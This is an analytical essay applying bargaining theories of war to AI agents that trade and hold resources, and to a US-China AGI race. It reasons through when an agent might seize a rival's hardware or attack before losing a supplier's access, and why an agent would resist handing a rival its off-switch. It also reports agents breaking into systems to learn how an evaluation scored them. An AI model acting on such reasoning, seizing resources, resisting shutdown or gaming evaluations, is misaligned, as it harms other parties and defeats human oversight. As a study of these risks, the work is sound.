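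The games also fix the power shift in advance, so everyone knows exactly when A will grow stronger and by how much, and A can't choose to grow more slowly. They therefore don't test Debs and Monteiro's argument about visible and hidden weapons programmes or Krainin's about slow growth over many periods. Abbink and colleagues suggest a version in which a player's gains today increase its strength tomorrow. They expect more preventive attacks in that version, because if A made only small concessions, it would also grow faster.

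None of the five games described in detail here includes trade between the players, so they can't test Copeland's theory or the claim that trade keeps the peace. A small change to the Nanjing game would allow such a test. Take the version in which fighting costs 1 token and is worth 15 to B, and let each side earn 4 extra tokens from trade in every peaceful stage. If A offers 10 tokens at the start and trade continues, peace is worth 18 to B, so B should accept. If trade will end after the first stage, peace is worth only 14, so B should attack. The researchers could tell B the chance that trade will continue, and vary that chance while keeping first-stage trade the same. To maximise its average payoff, B should attack when the chance is below 25 per cent. The researchers could also take tokens from B whenever trade stops, to represent Copeland's cost of adjustment.

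## Arguments for and against applying the theory to AI

Most writers who apply Fearon's theory to AI consider conflict between AI and humanity, or between states racing to build AI. Their arguments apply only partly to AI agents that trade with each other, because two such agents may grow at similar speeds, own the same kinds of property and reason in similar ways, unlike an AI system and a human government. The running example depends on only a few quantities, and each could be different for AI agents.

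### Fast and uneven growth

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Goldstein expects power to shift toward AI systems that have roughly human abilities and goals that conflict with humans' goals. Language models improve predictably as developers add data and computing power, so developers have a reason to keep adding more. Some abilities also appear suddenly, with models below a certain size failing at a task and larger ones succeeding. And AI systems increasingly help to improve other AI systems, so each improvement could speed up the next.

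Goldstein thinks sudden jumps in strength may be among the most dangerous shifts, because Fearon showed that two sides can sometimes negotiate successfully when strength changes smoothly. He also quotes Levy's argument that a rapid shift leaves the declining side less time to build up its own strength, find allies or reach an agreement with its rival.

The evidence for these jumps is mostly test scores. Goldstein points out that nobody knows how to convert a score on a multiple-choice test into a chance of winning a war. He uses this to explain why the two sides might misjudge each other. But it also weakens his argument about power shifts, because a model could do much better on a test without getting any better at breaking into a rival's servers.

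Human abilities change slowly, so almost any growth in AI shifts power away from humanity. Power shifts between two AI agents only if they grow at different rates. Suppose A has a strength of 2 and B has 3, and each side's chance of winning is its share of their combined strength, which gives A 40 per cent. If both double every three months, A's chance stays at 40 per cent however strong they become. If A still doubles every three months but B takes six, A's chance rises to 57 per cent after six months and 73 per cent after a year. In the running example, with a year as the period, this 33-point rise is just enough to rule out peace.

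Agents that run on the same underlying model would get each upgrade together. Jumps in ability are more worrying between agents of different design, because one might gain an important ability a few months before the other. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) mention analysts who think espionage would make any lead in AI short-lived.

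In Powell's model, a short lead can be more dangerous than a permanent one. Suppose A's chance of winning rises to 80 per cent for one period and then falls back to 40. During that period A is the declining side. It can secure 6.4 by fighting, while B can credibly offer it at most 1 + 0.9 × 5.2 = 5.68, so A attacks. B foresees this, and waiting is now worth at most 2.44 to B, compared with 4.24 if A's advantage were permanent. B would get 4.8 by attacking at once. This result assumes that the winner keeps what it has won after its advantage is gone.

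Goldstein also discusses bargains that would themselves shift power, such as an agreement on whether an AI system may improve itself. He sees no obvious compromise, because allowing some improvement also allows some shift in power. This seems too strong, since gradual shifts don't always cause war. Two agents might agree that one of them could add computing power in small steps. An off-switch is harder to bargain over, because an agent that gave its rival the means to shut it down would hand over nearly all its power at once.

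AI agents might also differ from governments in how patient they are. In the running example, B never attacks if its discount factor is below 0.65. If B expects a 40 per cent chance each period that its developer will replace it, and cares about nothing after that, its discount factor falls from 0.9 to 0.54. It would then rather take what A offers today than fight for a future it probably won't see. But an agent whose successors share its goals may care about the distant future as much as a government does, or more.

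### How much a fight would destroy

A smaller shift in power can cause a fight when the fight would destroy less. How much a fight between AI agents would destroy depends on what they are fighting over.

Computing hardware is the closest thing to territory, because only one agent can use a given chip at a time and an intruder may find it in working order. A thief who copies model files leaves the originals in place, so the victim loses its lead but not its ability to work. Money and online accounts exist in records kept by a bank or hosting company, which can freeze them once the owner complains. A stolen account may therefore be worth little unless the thief can spend its contents quickly.

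Defenders could also make captured assets worthless, for example by encrypting their files and deleting the keys. If an intrusion destroys 2 per cent of the prize and the loser can ruin a third of the rest, the total loss is about 35 per cent. In the running example, B would then not attack however fast A was growing.

A defeated agent has nothing to gain by deleting its files, and the winner might offer it a small share for leaving them intact, so an attacker may not believe the threat. Automatic deletion would make the threat more credible, but a false alarm could then destroy everything. The threat is useful mainly against preventive seizure, because it would not deter an attacker that only wants to stop a rival's growth, which deletion would also stop.

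An attack may also cost very little to attempt. In an essay for Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, the defence analyst Karl Mueller notes that strong defences deter an attacker only if a failed attack is expensive. Almost everything in conventional war is expensive, but some attacks on AI would need very little investment. An intrusion with a 1 per cent chance of capturing half the prize is worth 0.005 of the prize to the attacker. The attacker will keep trying if each attempt costs less than that and nobody can trace the attempts.

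The amount destroyed also depends on whether the two sides can keep a fight limited. Goldstein argues that human enemies rely on obvious stopping places, such as a coastline or the distinction between soldiers and civilians, and that AI systems and humans would have few of these in common. In his example, a limited war leaves each side with 0.4 of the prize and destroys 0.2, while a total war leaves each with 0.1 and destroys 0.8.

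Two AI agents would have more in common than AI and humanity do. Both would have servers, files and customers, so they could more easily settle on a rule such as leaving each other's backups alone. That would make a fight less destructive but, in the bargaining models, more likely. If the parties expect a total war to destroy 80 per cent of the prize, no shift in power will lead either of them to start one. The lack of stopping places that Goldstein describes is therefore a better reason to expect wars between AI and humanity to be terrible than to expect them to be frequent.

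### Whether a growing agent still needs partners

Because of comparative advantage, an agent can gain from trading with a partner that is worse at everything. Suppose every program requires one writing job and one checking job. In an hour, A can do 12 jobs of either kind, while B can write 2 programs or check 6. Working alone, A finishes 6 programs and B finishes 1.5. If B only checks, A has more time to write. A can then write 9 programs and check 3, and together they finish 9 instead of 7.5. If they split the improvement equally, each gains 0.75.

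*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) describes a similar argument about people by the economics writer Noah Smith. Smith thinks most people might keep well-paid jobs even if AI were better at every task, because the amount of AI is limited. But he notes that if energy can be turned into more computing, starving people to make more AI could be profitable.

The same exception applies to agents that can copy themselves. Suppose A can run a copy of itself on B's hardware, where it would finish 6 programs an hour instead of B's 1.5. They can still trade if A rents the hardware. Together they would then finish 12 programs an hour, and if they split the improvement equally, B would receive 3.75 in rent and A would gain 2.25. But A would gain 6 by taking the hardware, before allowing for damage. B no longer has any work to sell that A needs, so it depends on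 rent from hardware that A may soon be strong enough to seize.

The economist Robin Hanson, whom Mohseni also cites, thinks humans could live on income from what they own if all parties accepted the same law. That might work for weaker agents too, but only if someone reliably enforced the law.

Now suppose A learns to build equivalent hardware at a cost of 1 program an hour. A will then pay B no more than 1 in rent, and B will refuse, because B can make 1.5 by itself. A no longer needs anything B has, but taking B's hardware would now save A only 1. Mohseni reports that Matthew Barnett has made this point about humans, arguing that an AI that no longer needs them also has less reason to harm them. In this example, A is most tempted to seize B's hardware when A can use it but can't yet replace it cheaply.

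Barnett's argument is less reassuring if A's goals have no natural limit, because A may then want B's hardware as well as everything it can build. The argument also does not remove B's reason to attack. In the running example, B attacks if it thinks the chance that trade will last is below about 57 per cent, whether A would end trade out of hostility or because it can do the work itself.

Mohseni gives a more general condition for when exchange can protect a weaker party. In this model, the stronger party cares nothing for the weaker one, and could produce a fraction θ of its full output without it. The weaker party needs a share x̄ of the resources to keep working, and a share x<sub>h</sub> to be as well off as it was before the stronger party appeared. A division that leaves both better off than they would be without each other exists only if

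θ < 1 − max(x̄, x<sub>h</sub>).

If the weaker party needs 10 per cent of the resources to work and 20 per cent to be as well off as before, exchange can benefit both sides until the stronger party can produce 80 per cent of its output alone. This limit does not depend on how capable the stronger party is, so a very capable agent that still needed its partners would have to keep giving them resources.

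Mohseni expects AI to become more independent of people as it becomes more capable, but this is an assumption, not a result of the model. People might keep finding new tasks that AI needs them to do. Weaker AI agents might stay useful to a stronger agent in this way more easily than people would, since a developer can retrain an agent much faster than a person can learn a new skill. But the stronger agent could probably learn that skill just as fast.

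### Abilities that are hard to measure

Two agents may fight because they have trouble measuring each other's abilities, even if neither is growing and trade is secure. In the bargaining model, no division satisfies both sides if A's estimate of its own chance of winning exceeds B's estimate of A's chance by more than d/(1 − d), where d is the share of the prize that fighting destroys. They can disagree by up to 25 percentage points and still find a deal if fighting destroys a fifth of the prize, but by only about 2 points if it destroys 2 per cent. The same thresholds apply to power shifts between very patient parties, so both problems are worse when fighting destroys little.

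Goldstein gives many reasons why AI abilities are hard to judge. Tests of AI often have systematic flaws, researchers can't see how a system reaches its decisions, and systems behave unpredictably in unfamiliar situations. There is also no record of earlier wars to learn from. He recognises that both sides could be equally unsure and still agree on the odds, but he expects humans and AI systems to analyse evidence differently. He also thinks many people will be overconfident because they can't imagine an AI disobeying.

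Two AI agents would not have that particular prejudice, and if they learned from similar data they might arrive at similar estimates. But they would still have reasons to hide what they knew. An agent couldn't prove it had found a flaw in its rival's defences without giving the rival a chance to fix it. Japan had the same difficulty before its war with Russia in 1904. Rendall and colleagues add that a side might enter a confrontation without realising that the enemy had already broken into its systems.

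The 2025 report *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* says AI agents may have new kinds of private information but also new ways to overcome the problems it causes. It notes that private information can also disrupt ordinary trade. When neither buyer nor seller knows how much the other values a good, no set of rules can guarantee that they will make every deal that would benefit both.

In Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps thinks the most dangerous time will be a long period of uncertainty before very capable AI arrives, when states may misjudge each other. She suggests that faster and more open development could be safer. Openness would help reduce misjudgements, but it would not solve a commitment problem. It might also alert a declining side to a shift in power it had not noticed.

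Uncertainty can also discourage an attack. In the same collection, Fearon argues that if both sides may have broken into each other's systems, neither can be confident that a complicated operation will work. He thinks this could be a mild force for peace.

### Would states attack to stop a rival's AI?

The debate about whether one state would attack another's AI programme is the closest thing to a test of these arguments, because states already have conflicting goals, their own resources and no authority above them. The debate is mostly about the United States and China, and about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly, a system that can do most mental work at least as well as people.

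The argument for serious risk is that AI could create an extreme commitment problem. If the first state to build a vastly superhuman AI could then dominate every other state, nobody could punish it for breaking its promises. Its rivals might happily accept a share of the wealth the AI produced, but they would depend on that state's goodwill to receive it. In the running example, A's chance of winning would rise from 40 to 100 per cent, and B would attack unless fighting destroyed at least a third of the prize. Private information would increase the danger, because satellites can show how large a data centre is but not which algorithms run in it.

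*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who thinks a lead of a few months could be decisive, even against a country with nuclear weapons. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) compares the race for AGI with a nuclear standoff. In the standoff, let π be the chance that a first strike destroys the other side's weapons, D the damage from retaliation if it does not, and I a fixed cost of the attempt. Attacking is worthwhile only if the value of winning exceeds

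V* = [I + (1 − π)D]/π.

With I = 1 and D = 100, this threshold is 102 if the strike has an even chance of success and 910 if its chance is one in ten. The threat of retaliation therefore makes waiting attractive. The article argues that this threat is absent in a race for AGI, because the winner would dominate the loser so completely that the loser could not retaliate. This is an assumption of the model and the main point on which the two sides of the debate disagree.

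Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, warns in Kreps and colleagues that a state might attack if it thought a rival was about to neutralise its nuclear weapons. He calls this pre-emptive war, although it is preventive in the sense used here. Cold War leaders had years to develop the idea of mutual deterrence and to build contacts between their armed forces. Brundage thinks AI could change the strategic situation within weeks or months, forcing leaders to act on incomplete information.

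Fearon, whose theory the pessimists rely on, rejects their conclusion in his essay for the same collection. He argues that AGI could end nuclear deterrence only by enabling a first strike that destroys all of an enemy's weapons, or a nearly perfect defence against them, and he thinks both are unlikely. An attacker would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers and hidden stockpiles all at once. This would take thousands of uncertain steps, and nobody could test the whole operation beforehand.

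A state that feared such an attack could also respond in many ways. It could build decoys, disconnect its command systems from outside networks, choose its plans at random, or hide weapons on the seabed or even inside the enemy's country. Fearon notes that Russia is already developing a nuclear-powered torpedo, partly out of concern about American missile defence.

Fearon uses North Korea to show how well nuclear weapons protect a weak state. It has about 7 per cent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, but its nuclear forces make it quite safe from invasion. He compares conflict between nuclear powers to an auction instead of a wrestling match. The outcome depends on which side will accept more nuclear risk, and a weaker side that cares more can outbid a stronger one. A state that became enormously rich through AGI would still be unable to conquer a country that could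 destroy its cities.

In the bargaining model, the threat of nuclear retaliation limits what a state with AGI can take, so its rivals have less to fear from waiting. If the state with AGI has nuclear weapons of its own, a preventive attack on it would also do far more harm to the attacker.

In *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, an essay for Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, Weisiger (2025) reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. Weisiger argues that superior intelligence can't remove the risk from war, because a sensible enemy avoids being predictable. Germany's plan to conquer France in 1940 worked, but French and British generals could have cut off the attacking army if they had understood the plan sooner. Speed also has limits. In Ukraine, each side has responded to the other's drones with jamming and nets,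 and an army run by AGI would still need factories to replace what it lost.

One reasonable objection to Fearon's countermeasures is that if AI greatly speeds up science, an attacker might find weaknesses faster than the defender can fix them. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) notes that even modest changes to nuclear warheads typically take a decade. The objection applies less to cheap countermeasures such as decoys.

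Others accept that a decisive advantage would be hard to achieve but doubt that governments will agree. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) says such an advantage would require many demanding technical conditions, yet warns that America's adversaries may still be tempted into preventive conflict. Mueller and Weisiger also think stability will depend on what leaders believe about AI. Fearon himself is less worried about a planned first strike than about a crisis in which each side fears that the other will strike first.

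His argument also applies more to invasion than to small attacks. Mueller lists sabotage, assassination and cyberattacks among the ways to slow a rival's programme, and many of these would be far too minor for anyone to threaten nuclear war over. The victim might not know who was responsible. Even if it did, retaliating in kind might not deter the attacker, because a state losing the race could gain from an exchange that damaged both programmes. Mueller adds that a state which already has AGI might attack to keep its lead, citing Burdette and Demelash's *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

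A small attack might not achieve much, however. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* discusses a proposal for the great powers to deter each other by threatening to disable any AI project that goes too far. It objects that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. It adds that neither would know enough about the other's progress to justify a war, and that there is no obvious point at which to attack.

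On balance, Fearon has the better argument about all-out war between nuclear powers. A limited, deniable campaign against a rival's AI seems more likely, though leaders might struggle to keep it limited.

### What could take the place of nuclear retaliation

AI agents with no nuclear weapons would lack the protection that Fearon relies on. They would also fight mainly by breaking into each other's computer systems, and Weisiger thinks AGI is most likely to far outperform people in cyber conflict. Fearon recommends keeping the most important systems off outside networks, and Weisiger notes that even AGI would have no reliable way to get past this isolation. An agent that trades has to stay connected to its partners, so it could isolate its backups but not the systems it works with.

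Surviving an attack might be fairly easy. An agent could keep copies of itself with several hosting companies, and a rival could never be sure it had found them all, much as a navy can't be sure of finding every submarine. But a surviving copy also needs some way to hurt the attacker. It could damage the attacker's servers, publish its secrets or persuade its customers to leave.

These threats become weaker as the attacker grows. Damage worth 5 is half the output of an agent that produces 10, but only a twentieth of the output of one that produces 100. Mohseni makes the same point about the harm that humans could do to an increasingly capable AI. Losing a city does not become bearable because a country has become richer, but it is hard to think of a comparable loss for an agent with thousands of copies. The threat to stop trading also no longer deters the stronger agent once it can make its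 own inputs.

Reporting the attacker to humans might be the best substitute. If a developer or government could shut the attacker down, the attacker could lose everything, however strong it had become. But this works only while people still control the agents, and people with that much control could probably also enforce the agents' agreements.

Retaliation at machine speed would bring its own dangers. Brundage describes a "flash war", in which automated systems respond to each other so quickly that a small incident becomes a serious conflict before anyone can intervene. An agent that retaliated automatically might also hit the wrong target, since intrusions can be hard to trace.

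Weaker agents could also defend each other. Suppose A has a strength of 6 and four other agents have 2 each. Any one of them alone would beat A only 25 per cent of the time, but all four together would win 57 per cent. Goldstein suggests ways AI systems might organise themselves, including online votes, pooled digital funds and cyberattacks on members that break the rules.

Coalitions are hard to hold together, though. Goldstein repeats an example from Thomas Schelling, who studied bargaining and conflict, of a mob of twenty facing one man with six bullets. The mob could easily overpower him, but nobody wants to go first, so it will fail if its members can't coordinate. A could also offer members separate deals. If one of the four accepted and stayed out of the fight, the others' chance of winning would fall to 50 per cent, and if two did, it would fall to 40. Anyone who accepted would have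 to trust A to honour the deal after the coalition no longer existed.

A coalition that does hold together may also be more likely to attack. Suppose A is about to triple in strength to 18 while the others stay the same, fighting destroys a tenth of the prize, and δ = 0.9. A single agent's chance of beating A will fall from 25 to 10 per cent, but it would still rather bargain than fight. The coalition's chance will fall from 57 to 31 per cent, so by Powell's condition it should attack before A grows.

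## What present AI systems show

No AI agents yet hold their own resources and trade with each other beyond the reach of any court, so nobody can test the theory on them directly. The nearest evidence comes from frequent model releases, which show how quickly and unevenly models improve; a dispute between OpenAI and SpaceX, which shows how a firm reacts when it expects to lose a supplier; and experiments in which a few researchers asked language models to play the leaders of countries in a crisis.

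### How long a leader stays ahead

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, combines each model's results on many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4 had the highest score for about a year after its release in March 2023. OpenAI's o1 had the second-longest lead, at just over three months. The Decoder, a news site, reports from the same data that the lead has changed hands 17 times since Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024. Models held the lead for a median of about seven weeks, and each new leader beat the last by a smaller margin than when GPT-4 led.

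The leading models have also improved faster since April 2024. Epoch AI estimates that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before then and about 15 points a year afterwards, though the figures from before 2023 are very uncertain. The lag between leaders and followers is more relevant than this acceleration, because power shifts only when one side grows faster than the other.

One such lag is between closed models, which their developers keep on their own servers, and open-weight models, which anyone can download. Writing for Epoch AI in May 2026, Edwards and Emberson found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The average gap in scores was 8 points, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. At 15 points a year, 8 points would take more than six months rather than four, but progress that comes in jumps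 could explain the difference. Chinese models have trailed American ones by longer, with Epoch AI estimating an average lag of seven months since 2023 and a range of four to 14 months.

In Powell's model, a side with a temporary lead may attack before losing it, and this record suggests that leads in AI are usually temporary. But seven weeks is a short time to plan and carry out an attack, and a small lead may not help much in a fight. The index also covers only models that outsiders can test, so a developer with a better unreleased model could be further ahead than its score suggests.

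Agents may be more evenly matched than the models they run on. An agent that rents its model from a developer can switch to a better one as soon as a competitor releases it, so a new leading model would help every agent that could buy access. Uneven progress would shift power between such agents mainly if a developer kept its best model for itself or refused to sell access to some of them.

### METR's doubling times

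METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, measures progress by a model's time horizon, which is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives several doubling times for this horizon, depending on where the trend starts.

| Start of the trend | Doubling time | Growth in a year at that rate |
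| --- | --- | --- |
| 2019 | about 196 days | 3.6 times |
| 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |

The UK government's AI Security Institute later estimated that the length of tasks models complete 80 per cent of the time doubles every 4.2 months. Epoch AI also sees growth in METR's data speeding up by about 40 per cent in October 2024.

In March 2026 METR corrected a modelling assumption, which lowered its time-horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20 per cent. The correction is small relative to the pace of improvement, since a time horizon that doubles every 89 days makes up a 20 per cent loss in about a month. More seriously, METR said in May that its current tasks can't reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. Its estimate for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview was "at least 16 hours", so its estimates no longer show how fast the best models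 are improving.

### Why a score is not a chance of winning

These figures can be used in the bargaining models only with further assumptions. A simple version assumes that an agent's strength is proportional to its model's time horizon, and that its chance of winning a fight is its share of the two sides' combined strength. It also assumes that a follower's lag grows from four months to 14, the shortest and longest lags that Epoch AI found for Chinese models.

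| Doubling time | Leader's chance of winning, four-month lag | Leader's chance of winning, 14-month lag |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 89 days | 72% | 97% |
| 4 months | 67% | 92% |
| 7 months | 60% | 80% |

The leader's chance rises by 20 to 25 percentage points in every row, so in this example the growing lag matters much more than the exact doubling time. If the change happened within one period and δ were 0.9, the shift in the middle row would rule out peace whenever fighting destroyed less than about 14 per cent of the prize.

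However, nobody knows whether strength is proportional to the time horizon. If it grew only with the square root, the leader's chance in the middle row would rise from 59 to 77 per cent, and fighting would have to destroy less than about 10 per cent. If fights depended only on who owned more hardware, the leader's chance wouldn't change. The published scores fit all three assumptions equally well.

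A small gain on a test can also make a large difference in a conflict. If an intrusion takes ten steps and every step must succeed, an agent that succeeds at each step 80 per cent of the time will complete the intrusion 11 per cent of the time. At 90 per cent per step, it will complete it 35 per cent of the time. The same improvement may also help an agent defend itself, since an agent that is better at finding flaws in a rival's software can find and repair flaws in its own.

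To measure a power shift, researchers would need to have agents compete instead of testing them separately. They could give two agents their own servers on a closed network, let each try to take over the other's, and record which one won. They would repeat the contest after one agent received a new model and again after both did. The change in the win rate would estimate Δ, at least for that kind of contest. The agents should have about as much hardware, money and human help as they would in practice, because an agent that can run a thousand copies of itself may beat a more capable one that can run ten.

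This would take many contests. In the running example, a 7-point rise in A's chance of winning is enough to cause a fight when fighting destroys 2 per cent of the prize. To tell a 40 per cent win rate from a 47 per cent one with the usual 95 per cent confidence, researchers would need about 380 contests before the upgrade and 380 after it. They would also have to record how much of the loser's property still worked after each contest, since the same shift can be harmless or dangerous depending on that figure. Each agent's forecast of the result would also be useful, because in the theory a party acts on what it expects.

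### OpenAI's notice to Cursor

Cursor is a coding tool that lets programmers choose among AI models from several companies. Those companies also sell their own coding tools, so people worried that Cursor might lose access to their models well before anyone threatened to cut it off. Au-Yeung (2025) reported in the Wall Street Journal that Cursor's valuation had risen from $2.5 billion to $29.3 billion within a year, but that it was losing money and relied heavily on models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The article quotes a warning that a company such as Google might turn off Cursor's access and then build its own version of the tool.

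By then Cursor was a large customer with much to lose, and it soon had more resources of its own. Bloomberg's *AI Coding Startup Cursor Plans New Model to Rival Anthropic* (2026) reported in March that Cursor was about to release Composer 2, a model for long coding tasks. In June Elon Musk's SpaceX, which had absorbed his AI company xAI in February, agreed to buy Cursor for $60 billion. Fortune (2026) reported that SpaceX wanted a coding agent that could compete with those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Google, and that its AI division had been training a model with Cursor for several months.

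SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor on 14 August. Two weeks later, OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) that it intended to stop supplying Cursor with its models. OpenAI's contract with Cursor gave it a limited time to cancel after a change of owner. OpenAI proposed to end access on 12 November, giving the longest notice the contract allowed, and said Cursor would get no new models in the meantime.

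OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms of service. It claimed that Twitter, now part of SpaceX, broke a contract with OpenAI after Musk bought Twitter, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. OpenAI also felt more responsible for how customers would use its next model, Astra, because Astra would be more capable.

The notice lowered Cursor's expected trade with OpenAI before it had much effect on their current trade. *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX's Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026) notes that the existing models stayed available during the notice period. Programmers could also have kept using OpenAI's models in Cursor after the deadline by paying OpenAI directly. A study that measured only Cursor's purchases from OpenAI in early September might have missed the dispute.

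The ban on new models took effect at once, though, and such a ban matters more when models improve quickly. The notice period lasted 76 days, longer than the seven weeks or so that the typical leading model has kept its place. A customer limited to its supplier's old models for that long could easily fall behind competitors with full access. An AI supplier that withholds upgrades therefore partly cuts off its customer, even if it keeps selling everything it sold before.

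### How Cursor responded

Michael Truell, one of Cursor's founders, said he was sorry about the decision and was talking to OpenAI to resolve it. According to The Indian Express' *The SpaceX-Cursor acquisition just cost developers access to OpenAI's models* (2026), he put OpenAI's share of Cursor's user traffic at about 5 per cent. He also said Cursor had trusted OpenAI's platform as "neutral infrastructure" for its business. Musk wrote that he couldn't care less. Within hours, according to Business Today's *OpenAI vs Elon Musk* (2026), Anthropic said it would provide more computing capacity for its Claude models in Cursor.

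OpenAI extended the arrangement rather than cut off access on 12 November, and Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* reports that it set no new deadline. On 2 December, two days after SpaceX renamed Cursor "Grok Build", OpenAI announced a new agreement that kept its models in the tool and added Astra. Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) says the agreement strengthens the protections on how SpaceX can use the models and their outputs. Neither company disclosed the financial terms.

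Cursor's calm response fits Copeland's theory, which predicts that bad trade prospects have little effect on a party that isn't very dependent. If OpenAI's models served only 5 per cent of Cursor's traffic, Cursor could replace most of what it would lose with Claude, Composer or SpaceX's Grok models. But the figure came from Truell, who had good reason to make the loss sound small. It also measures current use, not the cost of adjusting. If many customers wanted access to OpenAI's models even though they seldom used them, losing the models could have reduced Cursor's business by more than 5 per cent.

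It is harder to show that Cursor adjusted because it feared a cut-off. It had developed Composer 2 and started training a model with SpaceX months before OpenAI's notice, so the notice can't have caused either. Earlier worries about access might have, but a company that pays its competitors for every request also has an obvious financial reason to build its own model. Anthropic's offer of more capacity and the negotiation with OpenAI clearly came after the notice.

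The case is also mildly circular, like the Japanese one. Cursor and its buyer made Cursor's access uncertain by agreeing to the sale, which gave OpenAI both the right to cancel and a reason to distrust its customer. OpenAI's stated reason resembles a commitment problem. SpaceX could promise to obey the terms, and a court could in principle enforce the promise, but OpenAI did not think this was enough. A contract gives little protection against a breach that the supplier can't detect or can prove only after years in court.

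Competition is another plausible reason. OpenAI sells a coding tool, Codex, and a cut-off would have made a rival's product less attractive. This would match Copeland's case of a partner that restricts trade because it fears the other side's growth. OpenAI didn't mention competition in its notice. The two motives are hard to separate, because a company that expects its customer to become a rival also has more reason to worry about how that customer uses its models. For example, the customer could use their outputs to help train its own model, which may be why the December agreement covers outputs.

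OpenAI has not explained why it changed its mind, except to say that technical progress by the two companies had made the arrangement possible. Clubic repeats some guesses from the news site TechCrunch. OpenAI may have wanted the revenue before selling shares to the public, and SpaceX may have wanted to protect a product for which it had just paid $60 billion. SpaceX may also have hoped to rent data centres to OpenAI, as it reportedly does to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month. Nothing confirms these guesses. If the last one is right, OpenAI and SpaceX each had something the other needed, and a wider deal could have been worth more to both than the original contract.

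The case provides little evidence about when a dependent party would attack. Both companies operate under laws that impose heavy penalties for breaking into a supplier's servers, and the contract gave them 11 weeks to negotiate. The case shows that two hostile companies can restore trade after one has announced that it will end, when courts can enforce the contract and the buyer has other suppliers. A single case can't show which of these two conditions mattered more, or what Cursor would have done if it had relied on OpenAI for 80 per cent of its traffic.

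An AI agent could depend on its supplier far more than Cursor did. If the agent's own reasoning runs on a rented model, the supplier can stop the agent completely by ending access, so any attempt to copy the model or take control of the servers would have to come before access ended. Japan's leaders faced a similar limit in 1941, since their fleet could fight only while it had fuel. A long notice period gave Cursor time to bargain, but it would also give such an agent more time to prepare an attack.

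### Language models in crisis games

AI agents entered outside systems without permission in 2026. The best-known case was the July attack on the AI company Hugging Face, and METR's account suggests that the agents were mainly trying to find out how an evaluation was scoring them, which is a different motive from preventive seizure. Simulations are a more promising place to look for a preventive motive, because researchers can control what the models stand to gain or lose.

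In an early study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera and colleagues had language models run eight imaginary countries, with the same model controlling all eight in any one simulation. All five models tested escalated conflicts in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases a model used nuclear weapons. The five included GPT-4 and Claude 2, which developers have since replaced several times. The study is therefore a poor guide to how current models would behave, but it showed that researchers could use simulations to study such behavior.

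Mazarr (2026) tried something similar with more recent versions of Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini in *AI as Strategist*, a chapter that the research organisation RAND lists among its publications. He imagines a future in which governments rely on AI for strategy and the models mostly play against each other. He gave the three models various scenarios, had them react to one another's moves, and then discussed the lessons with them.

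The exchanges suggested to Mazarr that AI strategists would make dozens of moves a day as they probed for an advantage. He also found that models that understood the risk of escalation could still make a series of moves and countermoves that led toward conflict. He worries that the leaders of both countries would be afraid to intervene because the other side's AI would keep acting while they deliberated. They might also stop wanting to intervene, since people tend to hand a decision to a model when they find it tiring or uncertain.

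This resembles Copeland's spiral, in which each side's precautions alarm the other, more than a preventive attack by a declining power. It may also matter for the other theories, because if two AI strategists can make dozens of moves in a day, a government has less time to notice that a rival has misread one. But Mazarr is concerned with models that advise or act for governments, so the gains and losses in his scenarios belong to countries. An AI that held its own resources might behave differently.

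Mazarr calls his evidence anecdotal because he used fairly few queries and scenarios and only a few models. The evidence shows that a spiral can happen, but not how often or what sets it off. The scenarios may be partly responsible for the spirals, since a model asked to pursue an advantage over a rival may treat continued moves as part of the task.

Neither study is a controlled test of what happens when trade, a power shift and the chance to seize something are all present. Quek's game could be adapted into one, using numbers from the running example. A language model would play B, the declining side, in four versions of the game. A's chance of winning would rise by either 20 or 40 percentage points, and trade would either continue or end after the first period. With trade worth 0.05 to each side, B should attack only when the shift is 40 points and trade is about to end. If the model attacked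 in all four versions, it would be aggressive for some other reason, and if it never attacked, it would be more peaceful than the theory predicts.

The researchers could then let B capture the source of its trade income, like the mine in the earlier example. With the larger power shift, B should attack if the risk of a cut-off is 15 per cent, although it would accept that risk if it could not capture the source.

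Researchers could easily run such an experiment thousands of times, but repeated runs of one model are more like questioning one person repeatedly than questioning many people. They would need to test several models and word the same game in many ways. They would also have to disguise the game, because language models have probably been trained on Fearon's article and many summaries of it. A model that recognised the problem might give the textbook answer whether or not it would act that way if it had something of its own to lose.

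## Ways to keep trade peaceful while power shifts

In the running example, B attacks because it expects 4.8 from a fight, while A's best credible offer is worth only 4.24. A proposal for keeping the peace has to close this gap of 0.56. The table shows how large a change each proposal would need to close the gap on its own. The amounts are multiples of one period's prize.

| Proposal | What it changes | Smallest change that restores peace |
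| --- | --- | --- |
| Capped growth | A's later chance of winning | From 80 to 72 per cent |
| A deposit that A loses by fighting | A's later gain from fighting | 0.62 less |
| Better defences for A | A's present chance of winning | From 40 to 47 per cent |
| A threat of retaliation | B's loss if it attacks | 0.56 more |
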